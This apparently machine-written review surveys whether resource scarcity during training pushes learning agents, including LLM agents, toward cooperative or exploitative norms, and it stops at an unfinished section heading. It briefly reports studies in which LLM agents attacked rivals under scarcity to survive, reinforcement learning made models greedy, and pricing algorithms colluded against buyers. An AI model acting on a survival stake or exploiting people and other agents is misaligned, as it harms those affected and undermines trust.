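# Do resource constraints during training push AI models toward cooperative or exploitative norms?

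## What counts as a resource constraint, a norm and training

A resource constraint is a limit on something an agent needs or uses. For an artificial agent, that can mean goods in a simulated world, such as food or energy, but also reward, computation, experience or time. A resource is scarce when agents together want or need more of it than there is. Researchers study learning agents under scarcity partly to model animals and people, and partly because AI systems already interfere with one another. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which many AI-run crawlers downloaded training data from small code-hosting websites and knocked some of them offline.

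The open question is which way scarcity pushes. Agents may learn to share and hold back, which is cooperation if it raises the group's total payoff at some cost or risk to the agent doing it. They may instead learn to grab, attack or cheat, which is exploitation: gaining at the expense of other agents, of people or of a shared stock. (Reinforcement learning researchers also say "exploitation" when an agent sticks with the best action it has found so far. That sense is unrelated.)

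### Why both guesses are plausible

Maasai herders in East Africa can lose their animals to drought, disease or theft, and they pool this risk through a relationship called *osotua* ("umbilical cord"). *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* compares livestock transfers based on need with transfers for which the parties keep accounts, and finds that the need-based rule does better in volatile conditions. People who may be destitute next year have good reason to belong to a group that shares, but need also makes a stolen goat worth more to the thief, who benefits immediately.

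Research on people has not settled whether scarcity promotes cooperation or exploitation. *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2013) reports on two games played by 120 herders in southern Namibia, some from land that yields 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare and others from land that yields under 100. In one game, players could pay to destroy part of another player's income, with no gain to themselves. About a third did, and players from the poorer area did so twice as often. In the other game, players contributed to a common pot, and the two areas behaved much alike. This suggests that spite and cooperation are not opposite ends of one scale.

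Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024), in *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, suggest that findings are mixed because the effect of scarcity depends largely on whether helping or taking restores what is missing. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, people who mainly missed their freedom cooperated less in a common-pot game, and people who mainly missed company cooperated more. The behaviour of other players also matters. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Scarcity and Cooperation*, kept some students short of tokens in a side task and gave others plenty. When about 70% of the other players contributed, students short of tokens contributed 58% of the time, compared with 39% for those with plenty. When only 30% of the other players contributed, the figures were 23% and 22%. The experiment had only 60 participants and created very mild scarcity, so it is more useful for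 forming hypotheses about AI models than as evidence about them.

### Limits that go by the same name

"Scarcity" covers several different manipulations, and some of them have little in common. Start with the stock itself. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulate groups that live off a common-pool resource, a shared stock that is hard to fence off and that shrinks when anyone takes from it. If a stock of size *X* remains after the harvest, it grows before the next round by

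*r* × *X* × (1 − *X*/*K*),

where *r* is the growth rate and *K* is the most the environment can hold. Each agent also consumes a fixed amount *c* per round, its upkeep, and the simulation removes any agent whose wealth drops below zero.

Regrowth and upkeep need separate treatment because either can determine whether the whole group can survive. Growth peaks at *rK*/4, when the stock is half of *K*, so a group of *N* agents can live indefinitely only if *N* × *c* is no larger than *rK*/4. For example, with ten agents, an upkeep of 1, a capacity of 100 and *r* at 0.5, the stock can yield 12.5 units every round. The group needs 10, so all ten can survive if they show restraint. With *r* at 0.2, the stock can yield only 5 units, and at least five agents will sooner or later starve however they behave. Doubling the upkeep with *r* at 0.5 also makes it impossible for everyone to survive, since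 the group then needs 20 units. All three cases could be called scarce, but cooperation can keep the whole group alive only in the first. Even the harshest setting in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), a survival simulation with language models, lets all the agents live if each draws 2.5 units from a shared battery.

Another kind of constraint is a reward that only some agents can win. *The Energy Society* (2026) introduces scarcity by cutting the number of paid jobs from 12 to 6 per round. A job that one agent takes is unavailable to the others, but overuse cannot damage the supply of jobs. If the total reward is fixed and agents can only divide it, whatever one agent forgoes goes to a rival, and the group is no better off.

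Other limits apply to the agent rather than its environment. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) separately varied how fast apples grew back in a game called Gathering, how steeply the agents discounted later rewards, how much past experience they stored to learn from, and how large their neural networks were. Only the apples are a scarce good in the everyday sense. For a language model, the rough counterpart of a small network is a cap on how long it may reason before it answers.

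A constraint can also be a short horizon or a deadline. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reduces the turns an agent has for its own task from 15 to 8 and then to 4. This limit creates efficiency pressure rather than competition, because one agent's turns take nothing away from another's. Under efficiency pressure, an agent does better by using fewer steps, or in other set-ups less energy or fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Helping a colleague therefore leaves the agent with less for its own task. *SCARCE* (2026) combines both kinds of limit, since its coding agents have individual deadlines and must also negotiate over a shared computing resource.

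### The social dilemma in four payoffs

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. In the simplest case two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, and four payoffs describe everything that can happen. *R* is the reward each receives when both cooperate, and *P* the punishment each receives when both defect. When only one cooperates, the cooperator gets *S*, the sucker's payoff, and the defector gets *T*, the temptation. Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

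- *R* > *P*: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- *R* > *S*: mutual cooperation beats being the lone cooperator.
- 2*R* > *T* + *S*: two cooperators together earn more than a cooperator and a defector together.
- *T* > *R* (greed) or *P* > *S* (fear), or both.

Greed and fear are names for inequalities here and imply nothing about feelings. Greed means that defecting against a cooperator pays better than joining in. Fear means that, against a defector, it is better to defect as well. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. With *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *S* = 0 and *T* = 4, an agent's own payoffs look like this:

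| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

An agent earns one unit more by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both agents defect for this reason, they get 1 each, a total of 2, instead of the 6 they would get by both cooperating. If only one defects, the total is 4, so taking turns defecting also earns them less than cooperating.

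Shortage alone does not change the dilemma. All the inequalities still hold if every payoff is halved, or if each agent pays an upkeep of 1 per round, which makes the payoffs 2, 0, −1 and 3. Shortage can change the dilemma if it shifts the payoffs unevenly or if running out is fatal. Under the upkeep of 1, a cooperator with no savings who meets a defector would then drop out and forfeit every later round, which gives the fear of being exploited more weight. But the same payoffs also give agents a reason to cooperate. Two cooperators save 2 units a round, while two defectors only break even and never build a reserve, so one bad season eliminates both.

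Because sharing and grabbing usually take many steps and an agent can do more or less of either, Leibo and colleagues apply the labels "cooperative" and "defecting" to whole policies. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. They trained policies in different settings and sorted them by a measure of conduct, such as how often a player fired a beam that temporarily removed its rival from play. Then they matched the sorted policies against each other and estimated *R*, *P*, *S* and *T* from the rewards. A game whose estimates satisfy the inequalities is a sequential social dilemma. Researchers choose the cut-off between cooperative and defecting policies, so two studies may disagree because they chose different cut-offs.

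### A norm is more than an average

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that a group shares, expects and usually enforces. If attacks double when food runs short, behaviour has changed, but this alone does not show that the group has acquired an exploitative norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) contrasts norms with brushing one's teeth in the morning, a very common habit that does not depend on whether anyone expects others to do the same. In one influential account it describes, people follow a norm provided they believe that others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think it ought to be followed (a normative expectation).

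A norm can persist even when the behaviour it calls for has almost disappeared. The same article recounts an anthropologist's report on the Ik, a hunter-gatherer people, during a famine. Starving hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share their catch, and they avoided accepting gifts. A count of shared meals would have been near zero, but the norm of sharing was evidently still in force, because otherwise the hunters would have had no need to avoid situations that called for it.

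*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests that need only behaviour, because small neural networks can't be interviewed about their expectations. The tests are whether the group converges on a pattern, whether the pattern disappears when the experimenter removes the agents' means of rewarding and punishing each other, and whether different groups started under similar conditions settle on different patterns. A pattern that survives the removal can still count as a norm if the group enforced it earlier. Animals that all drink at the only water hole in a dry landscape fail, since the landscape explains the convergence. Agents that each learn separately that grabbing works best also fail.

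Training can produce patterns that look much more like norms. Anagnou and Salge point to pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied in 2020, which learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. The prices differed across 1,000 runs with identical settings. The example also complicates the distinction between cooperative and exploitative norms, because the sellers cooperated with each other at the buyers' expense.

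Most experiments on scarcity measure only behaviour, such as attacks, transfers or the size of harvests. *SCARCE* is unusual in also tracking rules and commitments that agents carry from one task to the next. Gupta and colleagues likewise distinguish in their model between what an agent harvests, how much it thinks it should harvest, and the limit the group has adopted.

### What counts as training

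In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. When several agents learn at once, each agent's partners keep changing their behaviour, and the simplest methods treat those partners as part of the environment.

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text (pretraining) and then adjust further (finetuning), often with reinforcement learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls tools, tracks the state of the task and runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing. Most current simulations don't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

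Scarcity can therefore alter behaviour in three ways. Selection across generations makes more copies of policies that do well, weight updates change an individual network as it learns, and a fixed model may react to a prompt that describes a famine or a deadline. Selection and weight updates count as training because they make lasting changes to the policy. The reaction to a prompt is run-time behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of constraints during training.

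Piche and colleagues found that language models tend to cooperate in social dilemmas, but that standard reinforcement learning, with each agent maximising its own reward, made them greedy. Testing the models only before this training would have led to the wrong prediction. Outside social settings too, the effect of experience depends on whether the model is given a record of it or has its weights updated on it. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a model records of its earlier attempts at related tasks. Mean success rose from 28.8% to 49.4%, though the agents often skipped inspecting and checking the task in hand. Also updating the weights on those attempts raised success only slightly further, to 51.6%, but restored some of the checking.

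*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested fixed models and reports that larger ones carried out attacks under extreme scarcity, without any instruction to survive. Anagnou and Salge interpret such behavior as an "emulated stake": the model acts as though survival mattered because the human writing it learned from treats death as bad. On that reading, the behavior comes from past training on human text, not from training under scarcity. Repeated training under scarcity might strengthen or weaken the response.

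Some designs are hard to classify as either training or run-time behavior. In a donation game by Vallinder and Hughes, which Anagnou and Salge discuss, the weights never change, but the better-scoring half of the agents survive each generation, and newcomers write their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. This is selection on written strategies, because the population's strategies change lastingly. Gupta and colleagues have simple rule-based agents copy the strategies of richer peers, which is also selection. Their language model agents do not copy strategies and only read about how their peers have fared, so the language model results belong with the run-time evidence.

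## Evolutionary models of populations with limited resources

Selection across generations is the easiest to analyse of the three ways scarcity can change behaviour, because a few equations can describe it completely. In most of the models in this section, an individual keeps one strategy for life, and strategies that earn more leave more copies. The modellers had microbes, animals or hunter-gatherers in mind rather than AI, but their assumptions are explicit, so readers can see which conditions an environment must meet for scarcity to favour restraint.

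### Why defectors normally win

The standard tool is the replicator equation. If *x* is the fraction of cooperators in a population of cooperators and defectors, then

*dx/dt* = *x*(1 − *x*) × (average payoff of cooperators − average payoff of defectors).

The left side is the rate at which *x* changes. The equation assumes a very large, well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. It also assumes a one-shot game, so nobody remembers earlier meetings.

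In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Each player meets a cooperator with probability *x*, so a cooperator earns 3*x* on average and a defector earns 4*x* + (1 − *x*), or 3*x* + 1. Defectors always earn 1 more, so the equation becomes *dx/dt* = −*x*(1 − *x*). A population that starts with 90% cooperators has about 6% left after five units of time. Selection lowers the average payoff throughout this period, from 2.8 to 1.1.

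If every agent has the same upkeep, this gap stays at 1 and the dilemma remains. Modellers traditionally used limited resources only to fix the population size.

### Theft from the poor

*Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations* (Requejo and Camacho, 2011) models a population in which resource shortage changes the payoffs. Each individual has a store of a resource, which the environment supplies at a fixed total rate and which is distributed at random, regardless of strategy. An individual whose store exceeds 1,000 units splits into two copies with half each, and individuals die at random.

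Cooperators do not attack. A defector attacks whomever it meets, spends *c* units on the attack and takes up to *M* units from the victim, where *M* is larger than *c*. As long as victims have enough to steal, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A defector gains *M* − *c* by robbing a cooperator, two cooperators each get 0, two defectors rob each other and each lose *c*, and a robbed cooperator loses *M*.

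But a defector can't take what its victim does not have. Some cooperators hold less than *M*, so the average haul *H* is smaller than *M*, and the replicator equation becomes

*dx/dt* = −*x*(1 − *x*) × *p* × (*H* − *c*),

where *p* is the share of defectors who can afford to attack. The direction of change now depends only on whether the average haul covers the cost.

If defectors multiply, they rob each cooperator more often, so the cooperators' stores shrink and *H* falls. Once *H* drops below *c*, defectors lose on the average attack and reproduce more slowly than cooperators. As defectors become rarer, the cooperators' stores recover and *H* rises again. If individuals interact many times in a lifetime, the population settles where *H* roughly equals *c*. At that point neither strategy has an advantage, even though each attack still harms its victim.

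Requejo and Camacho estimate the final share of cooperators as

*x* ≈ *c* / (*M* − *M*²/2000).

With *c* at 300 and *M* at 700, this gives 300/455, or 0.66. The simulations settle at 0.54 from very different starting mixtures, so the formula is rough but its logic is right. If it gives 1 or more, theft isn't worthwhile even when cooperators are rich, and cooperators take over. This happened in one simulation where an attack used up 660 units and brought in at most 670. When an attack used up the same amount but could bring in as much as 970, both types survived.

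"Cooperators" here are those that don't steal, though they don't share resources or help others either. Not stealing benefits the group because every attack uses up *c* units. As *c* approaches zero, so does the estimated share of cooperators.

More surprisingly, the severity of the shortage hardly matters. When Requejo and Camacho cut the inflow of resources to a fifth, the population of about 10,000 shrank to about a fifth of its size, and the fraction of cooperators barely moved. An argument by the economist Thomas Malthus, which Requejo-Martínez (2013) recounts in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, explains this. Population size adjusts to the supply of resources until each individual has as much as before. So the 2011 model shows that finite resources can protect cooperators, but not that a harsher environment protects them better.

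*Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013) fixes the population size, as most machine learning experiments do. In this model, each individual holds either one unit of resource or none. A defector needs a unit to attack and loses it with probability *q* each time. The outcome depends on β, which is the attack rate divided by the resource inflow per individual and so rises as resources become scarcer. Only defectors survive when β is below a threshold of about 1/*q*³. Above that threshold, cooperators survive alongside them but never take over completely.

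At *q* = 0.5 the exact threshold is 7.58. At *q* = 0.2 it is about 125, so if theft takes few resources, scarcity has to be extreme before it protects anyone. Scarcity helps here because fewer defectors hold the unit they need to attack, whereas in the earlier model it shrank the average haul. Requejo and Camacho point to experiments in which cooperative strains of yeast and *E. coli* survived at low glucose concentrations, which fits the prediction.

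Limited resources alone are not enough for different types to coexist. Requejo-Martínez also reviews models in which some individuals use a resource quickly and wastefully while others use it slowly and efficiently. In a well-mixed population, that trade-off does not let the two types coexist. In Requejo and Camacho's models, cooperators and defectors can coexist because the defectors live off the cooperators.

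### When behaviour changes the environment

Theft in those models redistributes resources without changing how many arrive, whereas overgrazing and overfishing reduce the supply. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* points out that in a fishery, the relative reward for heavy and light fishing depends on how many fish are left, which depends on how many boats fish heavily.

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, add a second variable, *n*, for the state of the environment. It runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (replete). In the replete state the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the depleted state the rows of the payoff table change places, so that cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two. This leads to a pair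 of equations:

ε × *dx/dt* = *x*(1 − *x*) × [(*P* − *S*) + ((*T* − *R*) − (*P* − *S*))*x*] × (1 − 2*n*)

*dn/dt* = *n*(1 − *n*) × [(1 + θ)*x* − 1]

Here θ is the rate at which cooperators restore the environment divided by the rate at which defectors degrade it. When ε is small, the environment changes slowly compared with the population. The factor (1 − 2*n*) is positive when the environment is less than half full and negative when it is more than half full, so cooperators' share of the population rises when resources are scarce and falls when they are plentiful.

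With *R* = 3, *S* = 0, *T* = 5, *P* = 1, θ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the equations simplify to

*dx/dt* = 10 × *x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*)(1 − 2*n*) and *dn/dt* = *n*(1 − *n*)(3*x* − 1).

The environment improves whenever more than a third of the population cooperates. The table shows four states along one cycle.

| Cooperators (*x*) | Environment (*n*) | Change in *x* per unit of time | Change in *n* per unit of time |
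|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.79 | −0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | +1.32 | +0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | −1.32 | +0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.79 | −0.06 |

In the first state, the environment is poor and defectors are still making it slightly worse, but cooperators do better than defectors and multiply fast. In the second, cooperators are a large majority and the environment starts to recover. By the third, the environment has almost fully recovered, defectors do better again, and the number of cooperators quickly collapses. In the fourth, defectors slowly deplete the environment until the cycle starts again.

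The recovery depends on the model's assumption of an infinite population. When the environment has declined to the halfway point, cooperators make up only about three in a million of the model's population. They can recover from that share if the population is infinite, but in a group of a few thousand agents the last cooperator would almost certainly be gone, and without mutation or newcomers the group would stay depleted.

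When the payoffs in the two states are not mirror images of each other, the swings can grow or die out. Write the depleted payoffs with a 0 and the replete ones with a 1. The swings grow if

(*P*1 − *S*1)/(*T*1 − *R*1) > (*S*0 − *P*0)/(*R*0 − *T*0).

In one example from Weitz and colleagues, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.17, and the population swings between near-total cooperation and near-total defection. In another, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.63, and the population settles into a state with some cooperators and a partly filled environment.

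Weitz and colleagues mostly assume that depletion favours cooperation, by choosing payoffs that make cooperation the better choice at *n* = 0. They are open about this, and they also work out what happens under every other ordering of the depleted payoffs, always with a Prisoner's Dilemma in the replete state. If the depleted state is also a Prisoner's Dilemma, or if cooperation is the better choice there only when others cooperate, everyone ends up defecting in a depleted environment. If cooperation is the better choice there only when others defect, the environment may partly recover, or it may stay depleted with some cooperators in it.

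In the model, a population can escape depletion only if a cooperator among defectors does better in the depleted state than another defector would (*S*0 > *P*0). Even then, escape is not guaranteed. How fast the environment responds does not affect the kind of outcome.

Whether the condition holds depends on the environment. Weitz and colleagues suggest that it may hold for bacteria that use their own resources to make a nutrient that also benefits their neighbours, since the producers may have an advantage when that nutrient is scarce. It plausibly holds for vaccination too, because an outbreak gives each unvaccinated person a reason to get vaccinated. But a herder who spares the last grass while the neighbours' goats eat it seems to gain nothing. Later models, which *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) summarises, allow the environment to regrow or decay by itself,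 add larger groups and mutation, or limit the feedback to a neighbourhood. Modellers still have to choose the payoff for cooperating in a ruined environment.

### Making the loss follow the defection

In the model by Weitz and colleagues, everyone shares one environment, so a defector's damage falls mostly on others. *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019) gives each pair of neighbours its own environment. Individuals on a network play separately with each of their *k* neighbours. A cooperator gives up *c* of its own payoff to increase its partner's by *b*, and a defector leaves both payoffs unchanged. Occasionally a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the place, with better chances for those with higher payoffs.

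Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators. If the game never changes, this happens when *b*/*c* > *k*. This condition is hard to meet in a well-connected group. Su and colleagues mention a French high school where students had 36 contacts on average, so a favour's benefit would have to be more than 36 times its cost.

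Now let the value of the game depend on what the pair did last time. After mutual cooperation the two play a richer game with benefit *b*1, and after anything else a poorer one with benefit *b*2. The condition becomes

*b*1/*c* > *k* − ((*k* − 1)/2) × (*b*1 − *b*2)/*c*.

With 100 neighbours, a cost of 1 and a difference of 1 between the two benefits, the threshold falls from 100 to 50.5. For the high school, the same difference would lower it from 36 to 18.5. Cooperation can therefore evolve even if neither game would support it on its own.

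Su and colleagues also tested the other ways of linking behaviour to the next game, again with 100 neighbours. If the poorer game follows mutual cooperation and the richer one follows one-sided defection, the threshold rises to 150.5. If the poorer game follows both, the threshold is 101, slightly higher than with no transitions. What happens after mutual defection hardly matters. So impoverishment helps cooperation here only when it is a consequence of defecting, because a decline that comes regardless of what the pair does gives neither player a reason to cooperate.

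These formulas hold for weak selection, where the game has only a small influence on who reproduces, and they depend on the replacement rule. Under two other rules, cooperation never wins in a fixed game, however large the benefit. With transitions, it wins if *b*1 − *b*2 is more than twice the cost, for any number of neighbours.

### Bad luck, hunger and sharing

Equations like these usually leave out chance and starvation. Agent-based simulations, which track every individual, can include both.

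*Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation* (Andras, Lazarus and Roberts, 2007) starts from the observation that many species, from alpine plants to mole-rats, cooperate more in harsher places. Andras and colleagues first argue that a harsh environment makes the supply of resources feel less predictable. Suppose food patches hold 1, 2, 3 or 4 units with equal probability, which gives a variance of 1.25. If foraging in cold weather takes so much energy that a patch with 1 unit isn't worth visiting, the animal effectively gets 0, 2, 3 or 4 units, and the variance rises to about 2.2. They prove that harshness raises this variance in general, provided more than half of what the environment offers is still worth taking.

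The second part is a simulation in which less predictable income leads to more cooperation. About 1,500 agents move around a plane, and each repeatedly picks a partner from its ten nearest neighbours. Two cooperators split a bonus. A competitor who meets a cooperator takes the whole bonus, and the cooperator loses part of its income. Agents that can't cover their living costs die, and richer agents leave more offspring, which inherit their parent's inclination to cooperate, with a small random change. Andras and colleagues ran 20 populations at each of three levels of income variance, for 1,000 time units each. Among the populations that survived, those with more variable income settled at higher levels of cooperation.

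They interpret this as insurance, with cooperators spreading their risks. That may be right, but the simulation does not separate insurance from other explanations. The payoff table raises a cooperating pair's average income without pooling their risks. The bonus is also more often zero in riskier environments, and then competing against a cooperator gains nothing, so the temptation to compete shrinks as risk grows. Offspring start life beside their siblings, which lets cooperators help their own kin. The simulation also varied only the variance of income, so the claim that a lower average would have the same effect rests on the argument in the first part.

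*Emergence and Evolution of Cooperation Under Resource Pressure* (Pereda, Zurro and colleagues, 2017) models food sharing as insurance against hunger. In each period, each of 300 agents finds one unit of food with a fixed probability. An agent that finds food gives a fraction of it to one that found none, and every agent needs a minimum amount to avoid going hungry that period. How much an agent gives and whether it prefers generous recipients both evolve. After every ten periods, agents copy the traits of others who went hungry less often, with occasional random changes. Pereda and colleagues varied both the probability of finding food and the minimum need from 0.2 to 0.8 and ran each combination 30 times for 5,000 generations.

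Under low pressure, almost everyone eats, so selection is weak and the level of giving drifts randomly. Under moderate pressure, agents keep what they need and give away the rest, preferably to others who give. This comes close to a norm in the full sense, because the whole population does it and stingy agents are less likely to get help when they need it. Under high pressure, giving is mostly low and no strategy lasts.

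Sharing breaks down when food is scarce and needs are high because agents that find food have too little to spare. If each agent finds one unit of food half the time and needs half a unit, one find can feed two agents, and in principle everyone can eat. If each finds a unit only a fifth of the time and needs 0.8 units, four in five agents are hungry, and a finder can spare only 0.2 units. That is a quarter of what one hungry agent needs, so a gift large enough to save someone would leave the giver hungry.

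This is the clearest evidence in the evolutionary literature that the effect of scarcity can rise and then fall, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that agents cannot store food, so they lose nothing by giving away whatever exceeds the minimum. If they could save for a bad week, their generosity would be much harder to explain. The second is that hunger never kills agents and only makes them less likely to be copied.

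*Evolution of Cooperation on Spatial Network with Limited Resource* (Wang and Wang, 2015) models 10,000 individuals on a square grid, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Each individual's tendency to cooperate is a number between 0 and 1. In each game, mutual cooperation scores 1 for both players, defecting against a cooperator scores *b*, and the other outcomes score 0. The environment then divides a fixed supply of resources, an average of *s* units each, in proportion to the individuals' total scores. Any individual that gets less than 1 unit dies, and a neighbour's offspring takes over its site.

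Under these rules, an individual survives if it earned at least 1/*s* of the average. At *s* = 1.01 it needs 99% of the average, and at *s* = 1.9 only 53%. With a small temptation (*b* = 1.1) and the tightest supply, the average tendency to cooperate rose to nearly 1. Defectors surrounded by defectors earned nothing and died, as did isolated cooperators, while clusters of cooperators earned enough from one another to survive and spread into the gaps. As supply grew, the average fell back towards its starting value of 0.5. Abundance therefore prevented deaths but did not favour defection.

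When the temptation to defect was larger, cooperation peaked at a supply of about 1.2 rather than at the tightest supply. Defectors on the edge of a cluster earned so much that their cooperating neighbours starved first, whereas at low temptation starvation eliminates the defectors.

A simulation of Palaeolithic Central Asia shows how easily a modeller's assumptions can determine the result. *The Impact of Cooperation Under Climate Constraints* (Coto-Sarmiento, Namen and colleagues, 2025) simulates human groups in the Altai and Tian Shan mountains month by month for a century under four climates. Cold lowers the agents' energy and body temperature, and they can recover at sites with shelter and food. At the start, 20%, 50% or 80% of the agents are likely to cooperate.

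In this model cooperators consume less than defectors by definition, and only they can take the lead in founding new sites. Any advantage for cooperating groups in a bad climate is therefore partly an assumption. Whether cooperation spreads is a more open question, since it has a cost and agents also tend to follow the majority. In the equation behind that tendency, the change in the share of cooperators is proportional to

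(1 − α) × β × (payoff of cooperators − payoff of defectors) + α × (2*x* − 1),

where α is the strength of conformity and β here is just a scaling factor. With 20% cooperators and α at 0.8, the second term is −0.48, a strong pull towards defection that has nothing to do with climate. With 80% cooperators it is +0.48. Where conformity is strong, the starting majority can matter more than the shortage.

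### Neural networks that evolve in a world of regrowing food

In the models discussed so far, the modeller defines cooperation and offers it to agents as an option. In neuroevolution, each agent's policy is a neural network, and mutation and selection adjust its weights. Restraint or sharing then has to emerge from simple actions, as it would in a trained AI system.

*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) simulates thousands of agents in a grid of 200 by 400 cells. Food grows back faster where there is more food nearby, so stripping a patch delays its recovery. There is no reward, and the world never resets. Agents that keep their energy up reproduce, and those that run out die.

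In the run analysed most closely, food was abundant at first, and the agents that spread travelled fast and ate whatever they came across. The population boomed and nearly wiped out the food. A second type then became common, which stayed close to a patch and ate from it only occasionally, letting it regrow. After that, both types coexisted.

Hamon and colleagues then tested 50 evolved agents, each alone in small worlds with more or less food. Nine adjusted to the supply and were greedier when food was scarce. A likely reason is that sparse food spreads slowly, so there is less to gain from waiting. Consumption also rose when agents could reproduce during the test and create rivals, though it later slowed again.

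Scarcity therefore had opposite effects on two time scales. Over generations, a near-collapse of the food supply selected for agents that could hold back. Within a lifetime, the same agents responded to scarcity and rivals by grabbing food. Someone who only tested the evolved agents in a famine would conclude that scarcity makes them greedy and miss how they came to be restrained. The evidence is thin. Three of the five runs ended in collapse, so restraint did not reliably evolve in time. Restraint may also have been a way of providing for offspring, which are born next to their parents and inherit the patch. Hamon and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

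*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) studies provision for offspring. Up to 2,500 agents live on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where a plant is worth 20 units of energy. An agent can give that amount to a neighbour, which gains exactly what the giver loses. Hamilton's rule in biology predicts that such a sacrifice spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the genetic relatedness of the two, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the giver. Each agent is a slightly mutated copy of its single parent, so *r* between parent and offspring is close to 1. Between a human parent and child, *r* is one half, so the benefit would have to be more than twice the cost.

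Taylor-Davies and colleagues made life harder for infants only. In different runs, infants got less energy from food, often failed to eat, or often failed to move. When being fed lengthened infants' lives more, more feeding evolved, and more of it went to the feeder's own young. This benefit to infants accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of feeding. The relationship between benefit and feeding weakened when agents couldn't recognise their offspring. It weakened more when newborns were scattered at random across the map, so living close together mattered more than recognising offspring.

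The harsher runs changed the difference between what a meal was worth to the receiver and what it was worth to the giver, although adults faced no greater shortage. That difference also drives sharing in the model by Pereda and colleagues, and a famine that hits everyone equally can erase the difference. A general norm of generosity did not evolve, since feeding became more selective as it became more common.

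### Which assumptions decide the direction

Most of the disagreement between these models comes from four assumptions. The table shows three, but the fourth, whether sharing insures against bad luck, needs more explanation.

| Model | Effect of greater scarcity | Who meets whom | Do the poor die? | Does taking cost the taker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requejo and Camacho, 2011 | Smaller population, same mix | Anyone | No, deaths are random | Yes |
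| Requejo and Camacho, 2013 | Cooperators survive past a threshold | Anyone | No, deaths are random | Yes |
| Weitz and colleagues | Depends on the chosen payoffs | Anyone | No | Only through the environment |
| Su and colleagues | More cooperation if defecting causes the loss | Fixed neighbours | No, deaths are random | Only through a poorer next game |
| Andras and colleagues | More cooperation as income varies more | Nearby agents | Yes | No |
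| Pereda and colleagues | Sharing peaks at moderate pressure | Anyone, with a preference for givers | No | Keeping food can cost future help |
| Wang and Wang | More cooperation if temptation is low | Fixed neighbours | Yes | No |
| Hamon and colleagues | Restraint over generations, greed within a lifetime | Nearby agents | Yes | Only through slower regrowth |

Sharing works as insurance only if agents run short at different times. A Maasai herder whose goats die of disease can turn to one whose goats are healthy. If a drought kills everyone's goats, there is nothing to share, and a promise of future help is worth little to someone who may not live to receive it. Volatile income therefore favours sharing much more than low income does, and experiments that only reduce the food supply for all agents test the conditions less favourable to sharing.

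Repeated interaction matters because defectors on a grid have to keep dealing with the neighbours they have impoverished, while defectors in a well-mixed population move on to new victims. This protection weakens as the number of neighbours grows, since the threshold of Su and colleagues rises with it. AI agents that can contact any other agent on a network are closer to the well-mixed case, unless they keep records of how others behaved.

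The cost of taking is probably the easiest of the four to overlook. Scarcity protects cooperators in both of Requejo and Camacho's models because a failed or meagre robbery leaves the robber worse off. Where grabbing is free, as it nearly is in many simulated worlds, a poor victim is still worth robbing. (Some evolutionary models also charge agents for deliberating, which is a limit on the agent rather than its surroundings.)

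Death from lack of resources can favor either cooperators or defectors, depending on which are poorer. In Wang and Wang's model, defectors starve among other defectors when the temptation to defect is low, and cooperators starve when it is high. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that earns nothing stays in the population and keeps learning, unless the designer ties population size to rewards, as in Malthusian reinforcement learning.

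## Reinforcement learning agents in worlds with scarce rewards

In most of the reinforcement learning experiments below, several agents learn in the same simple video game, each only from its own reward. An agent therefore learns to leave a rival alone only if that earns it more reward than attacking, and it has to discover how to attack on its own.

### Gathering

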